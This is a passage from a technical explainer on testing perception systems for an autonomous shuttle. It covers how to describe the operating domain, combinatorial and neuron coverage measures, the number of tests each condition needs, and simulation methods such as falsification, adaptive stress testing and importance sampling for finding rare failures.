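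His second formula assumes that the true rate is about half the limit. It caps the risk α of rejecting such a system and the risk β (unrelated to the noise parameter) of accepting one whose true rate is at the limit. For a limit of 1%, α = 10% and β = 5%, developers need about 2,580 tests. β matters more for safety, although statisticians often allow it to be larger than α. The number of tests is inversely proportional to the limit. Wiesbrock mentions a system that detects 99.9999% of people on railway tracks, which would require about 26 million tests at the same risks, each with a person in the scene. He therefore recommends simulation.

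An average over representative tests can also hide unequal treatment. In Wiesbrock's example, a detector must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and the detector meets the requirement, although it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Testers can avoid this by fixing the skin colour in the network, drawing representative cases for everything else, and applying the limit to each group separately. The shuttle's developers could do the same for wheelchair users, who would otherwise rarely appear in the sample.

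There is still little evidence for the method, and nobody has yet shown that a failure rate calculated this way matches the rate in service. Wiesbrock reports earlier experiments in which even rough frequencies gave clearly better results than selecting combinations systematically without them. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary PEON to produce railway scenes for testing an object detector. But the published railway model gives its vehicles constant speeds and ignores dependencies between them. Wiesbrock says the next step is an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system.

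### Deriving the conditions from data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, start from recordings instead of expert knowledge. Their method takes in operating states described by numbers, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed, with labels for whether each state belongs to the domain. It places a smooth bump around each state inside the domain and makes the bump narrower where the data are sparse. It then combines the bumps into a membership score between 0 and 1:

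α(*x*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − α*ᵢ*(*x*)),

where α*ᵢ*(*x*) is the height of bump *i* at the state *x*. If a state labelled as outside the domain scores too highly, the algorithm shrinks the bumps responsible. Recordings held back from the construction then fix a threshold, so that the method wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future states of the same kind. It returns the score and the threshold, and a state is inside the domain if its score reaches the threshold.

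The team tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries, including rings and banana shapes, and on two versions of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The vertical version had 622,110 recorded states and the horizontal one 385,925. They compared each result with the known domain on a million new points. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the domain. But at a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid states, it accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% applies to states distributed like the recordings, which did not cover large parts of the domain.

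This caution is useful because a simple outline around all the data would include gaps where nobody has observed the system. In a region that the team had deliberately excluded from the vertical domain, such an outline wrongly accepted 55% of the points. The new method wrongly accepted 4%, and only 0.6% once it had received examples from that region. Christensen and colleagues stress, however, that the method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe, so a dangerous state in the recordings stays inside the domain. They haven't tested the method with wrong labels or with conditions that change after development.

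For the shuttle, the method would produce a region but no list of classes, and it has no obvious way to handle clothing, which isn't numerical. It would work better as a check on the experts' description. The developers lack evidence for any part of the experts' domain that contains no recordings, and the description may be too narrow if some recordings fall outside it.

### Extending the list

When a finding from the field doesn't fit the description, developers can extend the description by adding a value, adding a factor or splitting a class. They can do this even if they have already tested all 5,184 combinations.

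| Change | Example | New number of combinations | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value | "person on a kick scooter" as a fifth pedestrian type | 6,480 | 80% |
| New factor | glare: none, low sun, headlights | 15,552 | 33% if no earlier test had glare |
| Split class | "rain" becomes light and heavy rain | 6,480 | 80% if all earlier rain was light |

If an encounter matches no existing value, the developers have to add one. If it fits a class in which the detector otherwise does well, they have to look for what sets it apart, and then add a factor or split the class. They can keep the old tests but must relabel them by the new distinction. For a split by rain intensity, this is only possible if they recorded the intensity or kept the pictures. When they split a class in a PEON, the probabilities of the two parts add up to that of the original class. The developers can re-weight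 earlier results to match the new proportions, but this can't make up for a class that has no tests.

Developers can support a claim that the list is complete enough by going through the headings of ISO 34503 and giving a reason for each one they leave out. They can also show randomly sampled scenes to people who know the town. Wiesbrock found such simple simulations very helpful for reaching agreement with future users. Better evidence comes from recordings that were not used to draw up the list. If the number of encounters that fit no class falls from 60 in the first 1,000 to two in the latest 1,000, new values are becoming rare. Statisticians can use such counts to estimate how much remains unseen.

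But this check finds missing values more easily than missing factors. Before the developers knew about hidden feet, someone labelling the person with the crate would have entered only "partial occlusion". A missing factor shows up only when misses within a class have something in common, or when an independent monitor disagrees with the detector. The developers therefore need to examine failures inside the classes as well as encounters outside them, using recordings from the whole period of operation, since recordings from July will not include winter coats.

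## Counting how much of the domain has been tested

Once developers have listed the conditions, they have to decide what to count. Four tests can cover every value in the shuttle's table, but covering every complete combination of values takes 1,296. Most coverage measures fall between these extremes. To keep the numbers small, the examples below use the original six-factor table, which doesn't include clothing as a factor.

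### Combinations of a few values

A common compromise is *t*-way combinatorial coverage, which counts combinations of *t* values from different factors. "Night and fog" is a pair, and "night, fog and child" is a triple. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the measure as

*CC*ₜ(*D*) = |*D*ₜ| / |*U*ₜ|,

where *U*ₜ is the set of all valid combinations of *t* values and *D*ₜ is the set of those that occur in the data *D*.

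In the shuttle's table, weather and pedestrian type have four values each, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values. Pairing either of them with one of the four three-valued factors adds 8 × 12 = 96, and pairing the three-valued factors with each other adds 6 × 9 = 54, for a total of 166 pairs. The same reasoning gives 732 triples. The number of tests grows much more slowly than the number of combinations, because a single test covers 15 pairs and 20 triples.

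| *t* | Items to cover | Number of items | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | single values | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | pairs | 166 | 25 |
| 3 | triples | 732 | 64 |
| 6 | complete combinations | 1,296 | 1,296 |

(The figures of 25 and 64 come from orthogonal arrays, mathematical arrangements that spread combinations evenly. Slightly smaller sets may exist.)

The usual argument for stopping at pairs or triples is that most software failures come from interactions between only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes. That may not hold for neural networks. In conventional programs, a fault often sits in a branch that runs under two or three conditions, and a neural network has no such branches. Complete pair coverage also leaves many triples untested. Time of day, occlusion and pedestrian type form 36 triples, and 25 tests can exercise at most 25 of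 them. If the detector fails only for heavily occluded wheelchair users at dusk, the developers could test every pair and still miss the failure.

A coverage percentage therefore means little unless *t* is stated. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage for vehicle speed, approach angle and initial distance after more than 1,000 simulated scenarios. These figures count each parameter separately, with the parameters divided into seven, eight and nine bands. Nine well-chosen scenarios would be enough to reach 100% on all three, although the bands can be combined in 504 ways.

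Mixing several values of *t* in one score makes it harder to interpret. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging tests in simulated driving, calculates

*Cov* = α ∑ *w*_d *Cov*_d + (1 − α) *Cov*_pair,

where *Cov*_d is the coverage of one dimension, *w*_d its weight, and α sets the balance between single dimensions and pairs. Four tests of the shuttle can touch all 20 values and at most 60 of the 166 pairs, or 36%. With α = 0.5 they would score 68%, which sounds respectable for four tests. Developers who use such a score should publish its parts as well.

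### A longer list

Suppose the developers have tested all 166 pairs when a demolition site opens beside the shuttle's route, so they add dust as a fifth kind of weather. Dust can occur with each of the 16 values of the other factors, so the number of pairs rises to 182 and pair coverage drops to 91%. How far coverage drops from 100% depends on what they count.

| Items | Before dust | With dust | Coverage |
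|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 20 | 21 | 95% |
| Pairs | 166 | 182 | 91% |
| Triples | 732 | 834 | 88% |
| Complete combinations | 1,296 | 1,620 | 80% |

Adding dust to the list lowers every coverage figure although the detector is unchanged, as happened when the developers added clothing. Someone comparing two suppliers by percentage alone would therefore favor one that had overlooked dust. To prevent this, a coverage claim must include the version of the list as well as *t*. The developers have tested 166 of 166 pairs in version 1, and 166 of 182 in version 2.

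Four tests in dust, one for each pedestrian type, can cover all 16 new pairs and restore pair coverage to 100%, but they may reveal little about how the system performs in dust.

### Weights and impossible combinations

Ordinary combinatorial coverage treats a pair as covered after one test, however important it is. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let experts give each value a weight. The number of data points that a combination needs is normally the product of its weights. For combinations *c* of *k* values, coverage is

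*cov*ₖ = ∑ min(*n*(*c*), *w*(*c*)) / ∑ *w*(*c*),

where *n*(*c*) is the number of data points in the combination and *w*(*c*) the number required. If night has weight 2 and wheelchair users have weight 3, the pair needs six pictures. Four pictures contribute four of the required six, and a thousand extra pictures of adults at noon cannot make up the difference.

The paper's example has three conditions with three classes each, and six data points that fall into only three of the 27 complete combinations. With a weight of 2 for every class, coverage is 83% (15/18) for single classes and 17% (18/108) for pairs. The same formula gives 3% for complete combinations.

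They propose the method because complete combinations multiply so fast. Twenty conditions with three classes each have 3,486,784,401 complete combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, which seems to be a slip. There are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions and 27 combinations for each choice, which makes 30,780.)

Experts can also write rules that exclude impossible combinations. In another of the paper's examples, one rule cuts the 27 combinations to 21, and coverage rises from 11% to 14% without any new data. This is legitimate only if the excluded combinations are impossible, so developers need evidence for each rule. A rule excluding pedestrians on the carriageway in snow, for example, would remove cases that need testing.

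Cheng and colleagues showed that the method is technically feasible by building a prototype that chose scenarios for a detector of vehicles ahead and generated matching pictures. Their weights are still expert judgements, and the paper has no data on whether detectors with higher projection coverage fail less often.

### Situations and recordings

Developers can also count whole situations. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) traces this idea to Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, who proposed situation coverage for autonomous robots in 2015. They wanted a measure that yields a percentage and can reach 100% in practice. Kilometres driven and failures found don't meet these criteria, because distance has no upper limit and the total number of failures is unknown.

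By this standard, de Gelder and colleagues also reject counts of concrete scenarios. Weissensteiner and colleagues proposed several such measures in 2023 to show how well test scenarios cover an ODD. But the number of concrete scenarios is practically infinite, so someone has to group them before calculating what percentage the tests cover.

De Gelder and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, apply coverage to recordings of real traffic, from which developers often derive their tests. They sort the recorded scenarios into categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and attach tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". For a set of tags *L* and a set of categories *C*, tag coverage is

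*Coverage*(*n*) = ∑ min(*n*, *N*(*l*, *c*)) / (*n* × |*L*| × |*C*|),

where *N*(*l*, *c*) is the number of scenarios in category *c* with tag *l*, and *n* is the number wanted for each combination.

They tried this on drone recordings from six places on German motorways, which contained more than 200,000 scenarios. With 10 categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. It was lower for *n* = 100 because some combinations were rare. For example, only 12 scenarios had a vehicle changing lanes with another behind it in the next lane while some nearby vehicle moved to the right.

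Tag coverage cannot reveal a missing category, so the team also measured the share of recorded time that belonged to at least one scenario. It was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle was doing anything that the categories described. Coverage rose to 100% when they included a category for driving with no vehicle ahead.

Here a new category raises the figure, whereas dust lowered it. Dust increased the denominator by adding to the items that the developers must test. The new motorway category leaves the denominator, the recorded time, unchanged and helps to describe more of it. The figure is also easy to inflate. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would cover every moment of any recording and convey almost nothing. Software that detects scenarios where there are none can also raise the figure.

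A third measure is the share of nearby road users who take part in at least one scenario. For the shuttle, this may be the most useful of the three. Suppose 500 pedestrians came within ten metres of it last week and 460 of them appear in a scenario. The developers can look at the other 40, who may be doing something that the list of scenarios doesn't describe. None of these measures can include people the recording equipment missed. De Gelder and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage from completeness, which means that the data have no missing values.

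When developers cannot test every situation in the time available, they can begin with the riskiest. *Targeting the Right Situations* (2026) proposes this for drones in mines, and claims greater assurance for less computation. The order affects what they learn first, but not the coverage they have once they finish. It also relies on a risk estimate that may be wrong for exactly the situations nobody has tested.

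### Training data and test data

All these measures compare data with a list. Lanus and colleagues introduced one that compares two sets of data. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) gives the definition of this set difference combinatorial coverage as

*SDCC*ₜ(*B*, *A*) = |*B*ₜ \ *A*ₜ| / |*B*ₜ|,

which is the share of the combinations in *B* that do not occur in *A*. If *A* is the training data and *B* the test data, a result of 0 means that the detector has seen every tested combination in training, and 1 means that it has seen none of them.

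If the shuttle's test pictures contain 120 pairs and the training pictures lack 12 of them, the difference is 10%. Those 12 pairs are worth examining separately because they show how the detector handles combinations that were not in its training pictures. If the difference is 0, the tests cannot show how the detector handles unfamiliar pairs.

The measure depends on the direction of the comparison. If the training data contain 40 pairs that the tests lack, *SDCC*ₜ(*A*, *B*) counts them but *SDCC*ₜ(*B*, *A*) does not. Developers can also use pictures taken during operation as *B* to measure how much the town now differs from the training data. Like all combinatorial measures, it covers only the listed factors.

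### Coverage inside the network

Testers of conventional software also measure coverage inside the program, such as the share of statements the tests have executed. ISO 26262, the standard that covers hardware failures and programming faults, includes such measures. In *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), Borg, Englund and colleagues reviewed research and held workshops with Swedish automotive experts, and concluded that these coverage requirements do not suit neural networks. Almost any picture runs nearly all of a network's generic code, so a tester can execute every line and learn very little.

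Researchers looked for a substitute in the neurons, the small units of a network that each combine their inputs into one number, called an activation. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold *t*:

*NC* = |{*n* : *out*(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some test *x*}| / |*N*|,

where *N* is the set of all neurons and *out*(*n*, *x*) the activation of neuron *n* for test *x*. The standard test set for handwritten digits, with 10,000 pictures, covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so it seemed that even a large test set left parts of a network idle.

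The activation threshold strongly affects neuron coverage. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same activations give 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

Later measures look at activations in more detail. Most of them first record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, give these definitions:

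| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| *k*-multisection neuron coverage | sections reached / (*k* × number of neurons), after dividing each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections |
| Neuron boundary coverage | (neurons driven above their range + neurons driven below it) / (2 × number of neurons) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | neurons driven above their range / number of neurons |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | neurons that were ever among the *k* most active in their layer / number of neurons |

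Suppose a neuron's activations ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and four tests produce activations of 0.5, 3.2, 3.9 and 12. If the range is divided into ten equal sections, the tests reach two of them, so multisection coverage is 20%. The 12 is above the range, so boundary coverage is 50% and strong activation coverage is 100%. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) also includes a measure adapted from aviation software testing. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one version of this measure, which checks whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

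Surprise adequacy compares the activations as a whole with those from training. The likelihood-based version is

*LSA*(*x*) = −log *f*(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) estimates how densely the training examples lie around the activations for *x*. The distance-based version is

*DSA*(*x*) = *dist*ₐ / *dist*_b.

Here *dist*ₐ is the distance from *x* to the nearest training example of the class that the network has chosen, and *dist*_b is the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. If the distances are 2 and 4, the surprise is 0.5. To turn surprise into coverage, testers divide its range up to a chosen limit into equal intervals and calculate

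*SC* = intervals that contain at least one test / all intervals.

Cheng and colleagues doubted early on that coverage measures based on a network's internal activity would help much. A condition in a conventional program usually represents something its programmer had in mind. Developers cannot assign a meaning to an individual neuron in this way and can only try to work out afterwards what it responds to. A test that activates one more neuron therefore doesn't necessarily cover another kind of pedestrian.

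### Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

Two experiments from 2020 tested the idea directly. Harel-Canada and colleagues used adversarial attacks, algorithms that alter a picture slightly until the network gets it wrong, as with the panda. They added a term that rewards the attack for activating neurons more evenly, which let them produce test sets with different levels of coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 pictures in total, for eight networks that recognised digits, recognised everyday objects or predicted steering angles.

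They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set:

| Quality | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more errors | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking pictures | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Does not favour particular outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

If higher neuron coverage made tests better, most results should have been in the middle column. The team warns against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but does not call the measure useless.

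Yan and colleagues tested whether coverage helps to improve a network, using eight image classifiers and three image datasets. In each of ten rounds, they added 250 altered pictures to the training data, choosing those that raised coverage most, and retrained the network. Coverage grew, but resistance to attacks did not improve steadily with it. The correlations between 12 coverage measures and 11 measures of quality all lay between −0.4 and 0.4. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, the original training data already gave a neuron coverage of 100%, so the added pictures could not raise it.

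Other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) based its conclusion on 100 trained networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated the work of Yan and colleagues and confirmed that gradient-based attacks work better than coverage-driven methods. Earlier work had reported that tests with high coverage found many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a plausible explanation: the methods that produced those tests were already searching for adversarial images, and the faults were probably found because of that search rather than the high coverage.

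These experiments mostly count successful attacks as faults, which limits how far they apply to the shuttle, since a pedestrian in reflective strips is not an attack. The results are strong evidence against treating neuron coverage as a general sign of good testing, but they don't show how well neuron coverage would find natural triggering conditions.

Research on these measures has continued. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from the analogy with program statements. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examine Neural Coverage (NLC), a leading recent measure that uses the spread of activations and the correlations between neurons, and avoids thresholds. Their main objection is that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron activations of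 +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5, reduces it to 62.5.

The inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final value is 62.5 if the tests at ±5 come first and 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order alone lowered the coverage by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so it cannot be a percentage or be used to decide when to stop testing. Combinatorial coverage avoids these problems. Its value can fall when the list grows, as it did with dust, but never because of an additional test.

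Kim and colleagues also question how researchers compare such measures. The NLC study ranked them on the assumption that a more varied test set must have higher coverage. But coverage and variety are different, and the field has no accepted standard for deciding which measure is right. Kim and colleagues mention input domain coverage as one alternative that correlates strongly with fault detection. It uses a second network to extract features from the pictures and counts combinations of those features, so it is closer to the shuttle's table than to neuron coverage. For now, the percentage of neurons a test set activates is weak evidence of how much of the domain it covers.

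### How many tests each cell needs

People can at least understand the combinations on a list, but testing a combination once shows little about a function that fails some of the time. Engineers call each complete combination a cell. If the function passes a single test in one of the 1,296 cells, the developers can only say with 95% confidence that its miss rate in that cell is below 95%.

The 1,296 tests are more informative together. If the detector passes them all, its average miss rate, weighting every cell equally, is below about 0.23% at the same confidence. But the miss rate in a single cell could still be very high, and the average isn't the miss rate in service, because some cells occur more often than others.

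Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, include the number of tests in their definition of coverage. They look for the smallest set of scenarios that contains enough tests in every cell, tests at the boundaries between bands, every pair or triple of the influential factors, and enough tests for each malfunction that a hazard analysis has identified. Developers then add tests in high-risk cells to make the estimates there more precise, and weight the results by how often the vehicle will meet each situation.

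For the number of tests in a cell, they use

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured success rate and δ the probability of exceeding it. For an error of 5 percentage points and δ = 5%, each cell needs 738 independent tests.

The paper says that this holds for every cell at once, but the formula covers only one cell at a time. With 1,296 cells, a 5% chance of error in each allows about 65 to be wrong on average. To limit the chance of any error in the table to 5%, developers can divide δ by the number of cells, which raises the requirement to 2,172 tests per cell.

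Developers may want to show only that the miss rate is below a limit *p*. If the detector passes every test, the number of tests *n* must satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, that is 299 tests in a single cell.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests for one cell | Tests per cell for all 1,296 | Total for all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate known to within 5 points | 738 | 2,172 | 2.8 million |
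| Success rate known to within 1 point | 18,445 | 54,280 | 70 million |
| Miss rate below 1%, with no misses observed | 299 | 1,012 | 1.3 million |

The tests must be independent, so repeating the same simulated scene 299 times doesn't count as 299 tests. Developers have to vary the person, the position and everything else the cell doesn't specify.

Arab and colleagues do not meet their own requirement in their case study, in which a truck blocks a T-junction and the vehicle has to brake or swerve. They simulated 1,165 feasible combinations of speed and time to collision once each, and reported 100% coverage of the parameter space. All these runs used a dry road and the same truck speed. The levels in the paper's table give 39,560 possiblerows when fully crossed, some of them physically impossible, while the whole study ran 1,880 simulations. The fine grid was clearly useful, though, because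 the limit for avoiding a collision estimated from a coarse grid of 25 simulations was off by up to half a second.

Few developers can run millions of tests, especially on real streets, so they may settle for a claim about pairs. They can repeat the set of 25 tests that covers all pairs, reshuffling the values each time so that each pair appears with different other values. After 299 rounds, or 7,475 tests, each pair has been tested at least 299 times. A claim about all 166 pairs at once requires 807 rounds, or 20,175 tests, all without a miss.

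Checking only pairs can hide a detector's total failure in one complete combination. The pair "night and wheelchair user", for example, contains 108 complete combinations. If these are equally common in the tests and the detector misses everyone in one of them and nobody in the others, its miss rate for the pair is 0.9%, which satisfies the 1% limit.

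## Finding failures by search and simulation

Testing conditions in pairs can miss a failure that occurs mostly in one complete combination of them. To find such failures, developers can run the system in a simulator and have an algorithm search for situations that make it fail.

### Why random tests find so little

Suppose developers draw tests at random in the proportions of real traffic. They want to know the failure probability *p* to within 30% of its value, with 90% confidence. This takes about

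*n* ≈ (1.645 / 0.3)² / *p* ≈ 30 / *p*

tests, or enough to see 30 failures. If the system fails once in 1,000 encounters, 30,000 tests will do. If a simulated car crashes in 0.000016% of its test drives, the developers need 190 million, and in nearly all of them nothing happens.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for which algorithms can do better. In all three, the algorithm treats the system as a black box, choosing the inputs and observing the outcome without using any knowledge of the network inside.

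| Task | What the algorithm looks for | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | any situation in which the system violates a requirement | how often it occurs, and whether there are others |
| Most-likely failure analysis | the most probable failure under a model of the environment | how probable all failures are together |
| Failure probability estimation | the total probability of failure under that model | whether the model and the simulator are right |

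### Falsification

In falsification, developers write the requirement as a formula and choose a cost function that measures how close a run came to violating it. An optimisation algorithm then varies the situation to lower the function's value until it finds a violation or runs out of time.

In the shuttle's case, the number can be the distance left over after braking. The shuttle travels at 5 m/s on a dry road, and a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead. If the detector takes τ seconds to report the pedestrian, the margin is

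*m* = 10 − 5 × (0.5 + τ) − 5² / (2 × 4) ≈ 4.4 − 5τ metres.

Suppose the detector takes 0.2 seconds to detect a person in a white coat and 0.6 seconds to detect one in a grey coat. Both tests pass, but the margin falls from 3.4 to 1.4 metres. The algorithm therefore keeps the grey coat and varies other conditions. When it adds a low sun behind the pedestrian, detection takes 0.9 seconds, the margin becomes −0.1 metres, and the shuttle hits the person. A random search would have recorded the first two tests as passes without using their margins to choose the next test.

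This works only if the margin shrinks gradually on the way to the failure. With reflective strips it may not, since two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's tests never slowed for them. An algorithm that has not yet tried strips would then have no shrinking margin to follow. Corso and colleagues also warn that the cost can change abruptly, and that a quantity measured in large numbers can outweigh the others.

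Falsification also tends to settle on one failure, such as the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). It works poorly when many road users move independently, because each one adds more possible movements to search.

A search may find no failures because the detector is good or because the search is poor. Corso and colleagues say that confidence grows with further sampling, but that proving the absence of failures could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. Developers can check the search by running it on an older version of the detector whose failures they know. If the search misses those failures, finding none in the new version is weak evidence that there are none.

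### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulation for the most probable failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and reward. At each moment of the simulation, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's next step or an error in a distance reading. Its reward is higher if the run ends in a failure and lower for each improbable choice along the way. Without that penalty, the algorithm may produce absurd collisions, such as three people leaping in front of the shuttle from different sides at once.

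The probabilities of successive disturbances multiply, so the algorithm adds their logarithms. If a collision requires a pedestrian to step out without looking (probability 0.01) and a late detection (0.1), the path has a probability of 0.001 and a log score of −6.9. A collision that requires three disturbances of probability 0.01 each scores −13.8, so the algorithm ranks it below the first.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The researchers searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator was too complicated to control directly, so the algorithm chose the starting values of the simulator's random-number generators. It found several categories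 of near collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. The researchers also compared the prototype with the older system, TCAS. Their results contributed to the certification case that led RTCA, an American aviation standards body, to accept ACAS X.

The probability of the most likely failure is still a poor measure of the overall risk. If one failure path has a probability of one in a million, and 50,000 others have a probability of one in ten million each, the algorithm returns the first path, although the others have a combined probability of 0.5%.

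### Importance sampling

To estimate the overall risk, developers can test dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in the town and *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests. The estimated failure probability is

*P̂* = (1/*n*) ∑ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*),

where *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if test *i* ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio *p*/*q* is the weight of the test.

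Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked vehicle in 0.1% of the shuttle's encounters. The shuttle hits the child in 5% of these encounters, and hits someone in 0.001% of all others. Its true collision rate is 0.006%. The developers don't know this rate, and 10,000 random tests would probably contain no collision, so they make half of their 10,000 tests run-outs.

| | Run-outs | Other encounters |
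|---|---|---|
| Share in the town, *p* | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share in the tests, *q* | 50% | 50% |
| Weight, *p*/*q* | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Collisions observed | 250 | 0 |

The unweighted rate is 2.5%, over 400 times the true rate. The weighted estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.005%, which is close to the true rate but slightly low because no ordinary encounter ended in a collision. About one test series in 20 would include such a collision, which would have a weight of 1.998 and raise the estimate to 0.025%, four times the true rate. The method gives the right answer when averaged over many series, but a single series can look precise while missing the part of the risk that the developers tested least.

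The method requires *q* to be above zero wherever a failure is possible. If the developers tested only run-outs, no number of tests would reveal the other collisions. The method also requires the correct *p*. If children actually run out in 0.3% of encounters, the true rate is about 0.016%, but the estimate stays at 0.005% and nothing in the test results would show the error. Probabilities such as those in Wiesbrock's ontologies are therefore part of the evidence.

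Developers can combine search and estimation. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the Norwegian assurance company DNV recommends finding the likely failure region, concentrating tests there, and then certifying the resulting probability.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In a simulated drive, every choice by every other vehicle multiplies the weight by a factor *p*/*q*. A hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to nearly 14,000, and a hundred factors of 0.9 to 0.00003, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) reduces this problem by rarely changing how the other vehicles behave. They drive as people do in recordings of real traffic, which keeps the factor at 1, except at selected moments when a neural network makes one of them perform a hostile manoeuvre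 with a learned probability.

Such a network is hard to train because most moments of driving contain no information about crashes. The team therefore removed the moments when no crash was near and joined the rest together, which is why they call the learning "dense". In a preliminary experiment, where the only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the complete data made no progress.

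The team then counted how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with trained vehicles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
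| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

The evidence for the simulated motorway is strong. Feng and colleagues ran about 234 million drives in natural traffic and 3.15 million with the trained vehicles, which raised the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000. After weighting, the two sets of results agreed on the overall crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes, within the precision of the experiment.

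On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. Nobody drove 25 million tests for comparison, so these experiments show how quickly the estimate settles but cannot confirm that it is right. This matters because one variant of the training produced an environment with many crashes that still underestimated the crash rate. The team noticed this by comparing it with the natural simulation. The "natural" traffic is itself a model, and the counts omit the simulations used for training.

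The study varied the roads and the other vehicles, two of the six layers in a common description of driving scenarios, and left out weather. It tested how a car behaves in traffic, so the shuttle's developers could not use it to check whether their camera recognises a wheelchair user at dusk.

Later work loosened some of these limits. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the method to test vehicles that differ from the stand-in models used for training. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at the University of Michigan, is an open-source simulator that connects to complete driving software and adds roadworks, weather, cyclists and pedestrians. Each disturbance has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver may fail to brake when a vehicle less than 20 metres ahead is at least 5 m/s slower.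 The team adjusts the probabilities until the simulated accident rate matches crash statistics. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) proposes searching over the complete movements of all road users, with a penalty that grows as their behaviour departs from normal traffic.

### Valid and spurious failures

A search can also produce failures that don't count against the system. If the shuttle runs only by day, missing a pedestrian at midnight doesn't violate its coverage claim. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a framework called REAL. A failure is valid only if the system violates a requirement and the scenario passes an admissibility test, a set of rules for what is physically plausible and inside the stated domain. All other failures are spurious, but they can still be useful because they may reveal a limit that nobody had stated,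 such as the density of fog in which the system must work.

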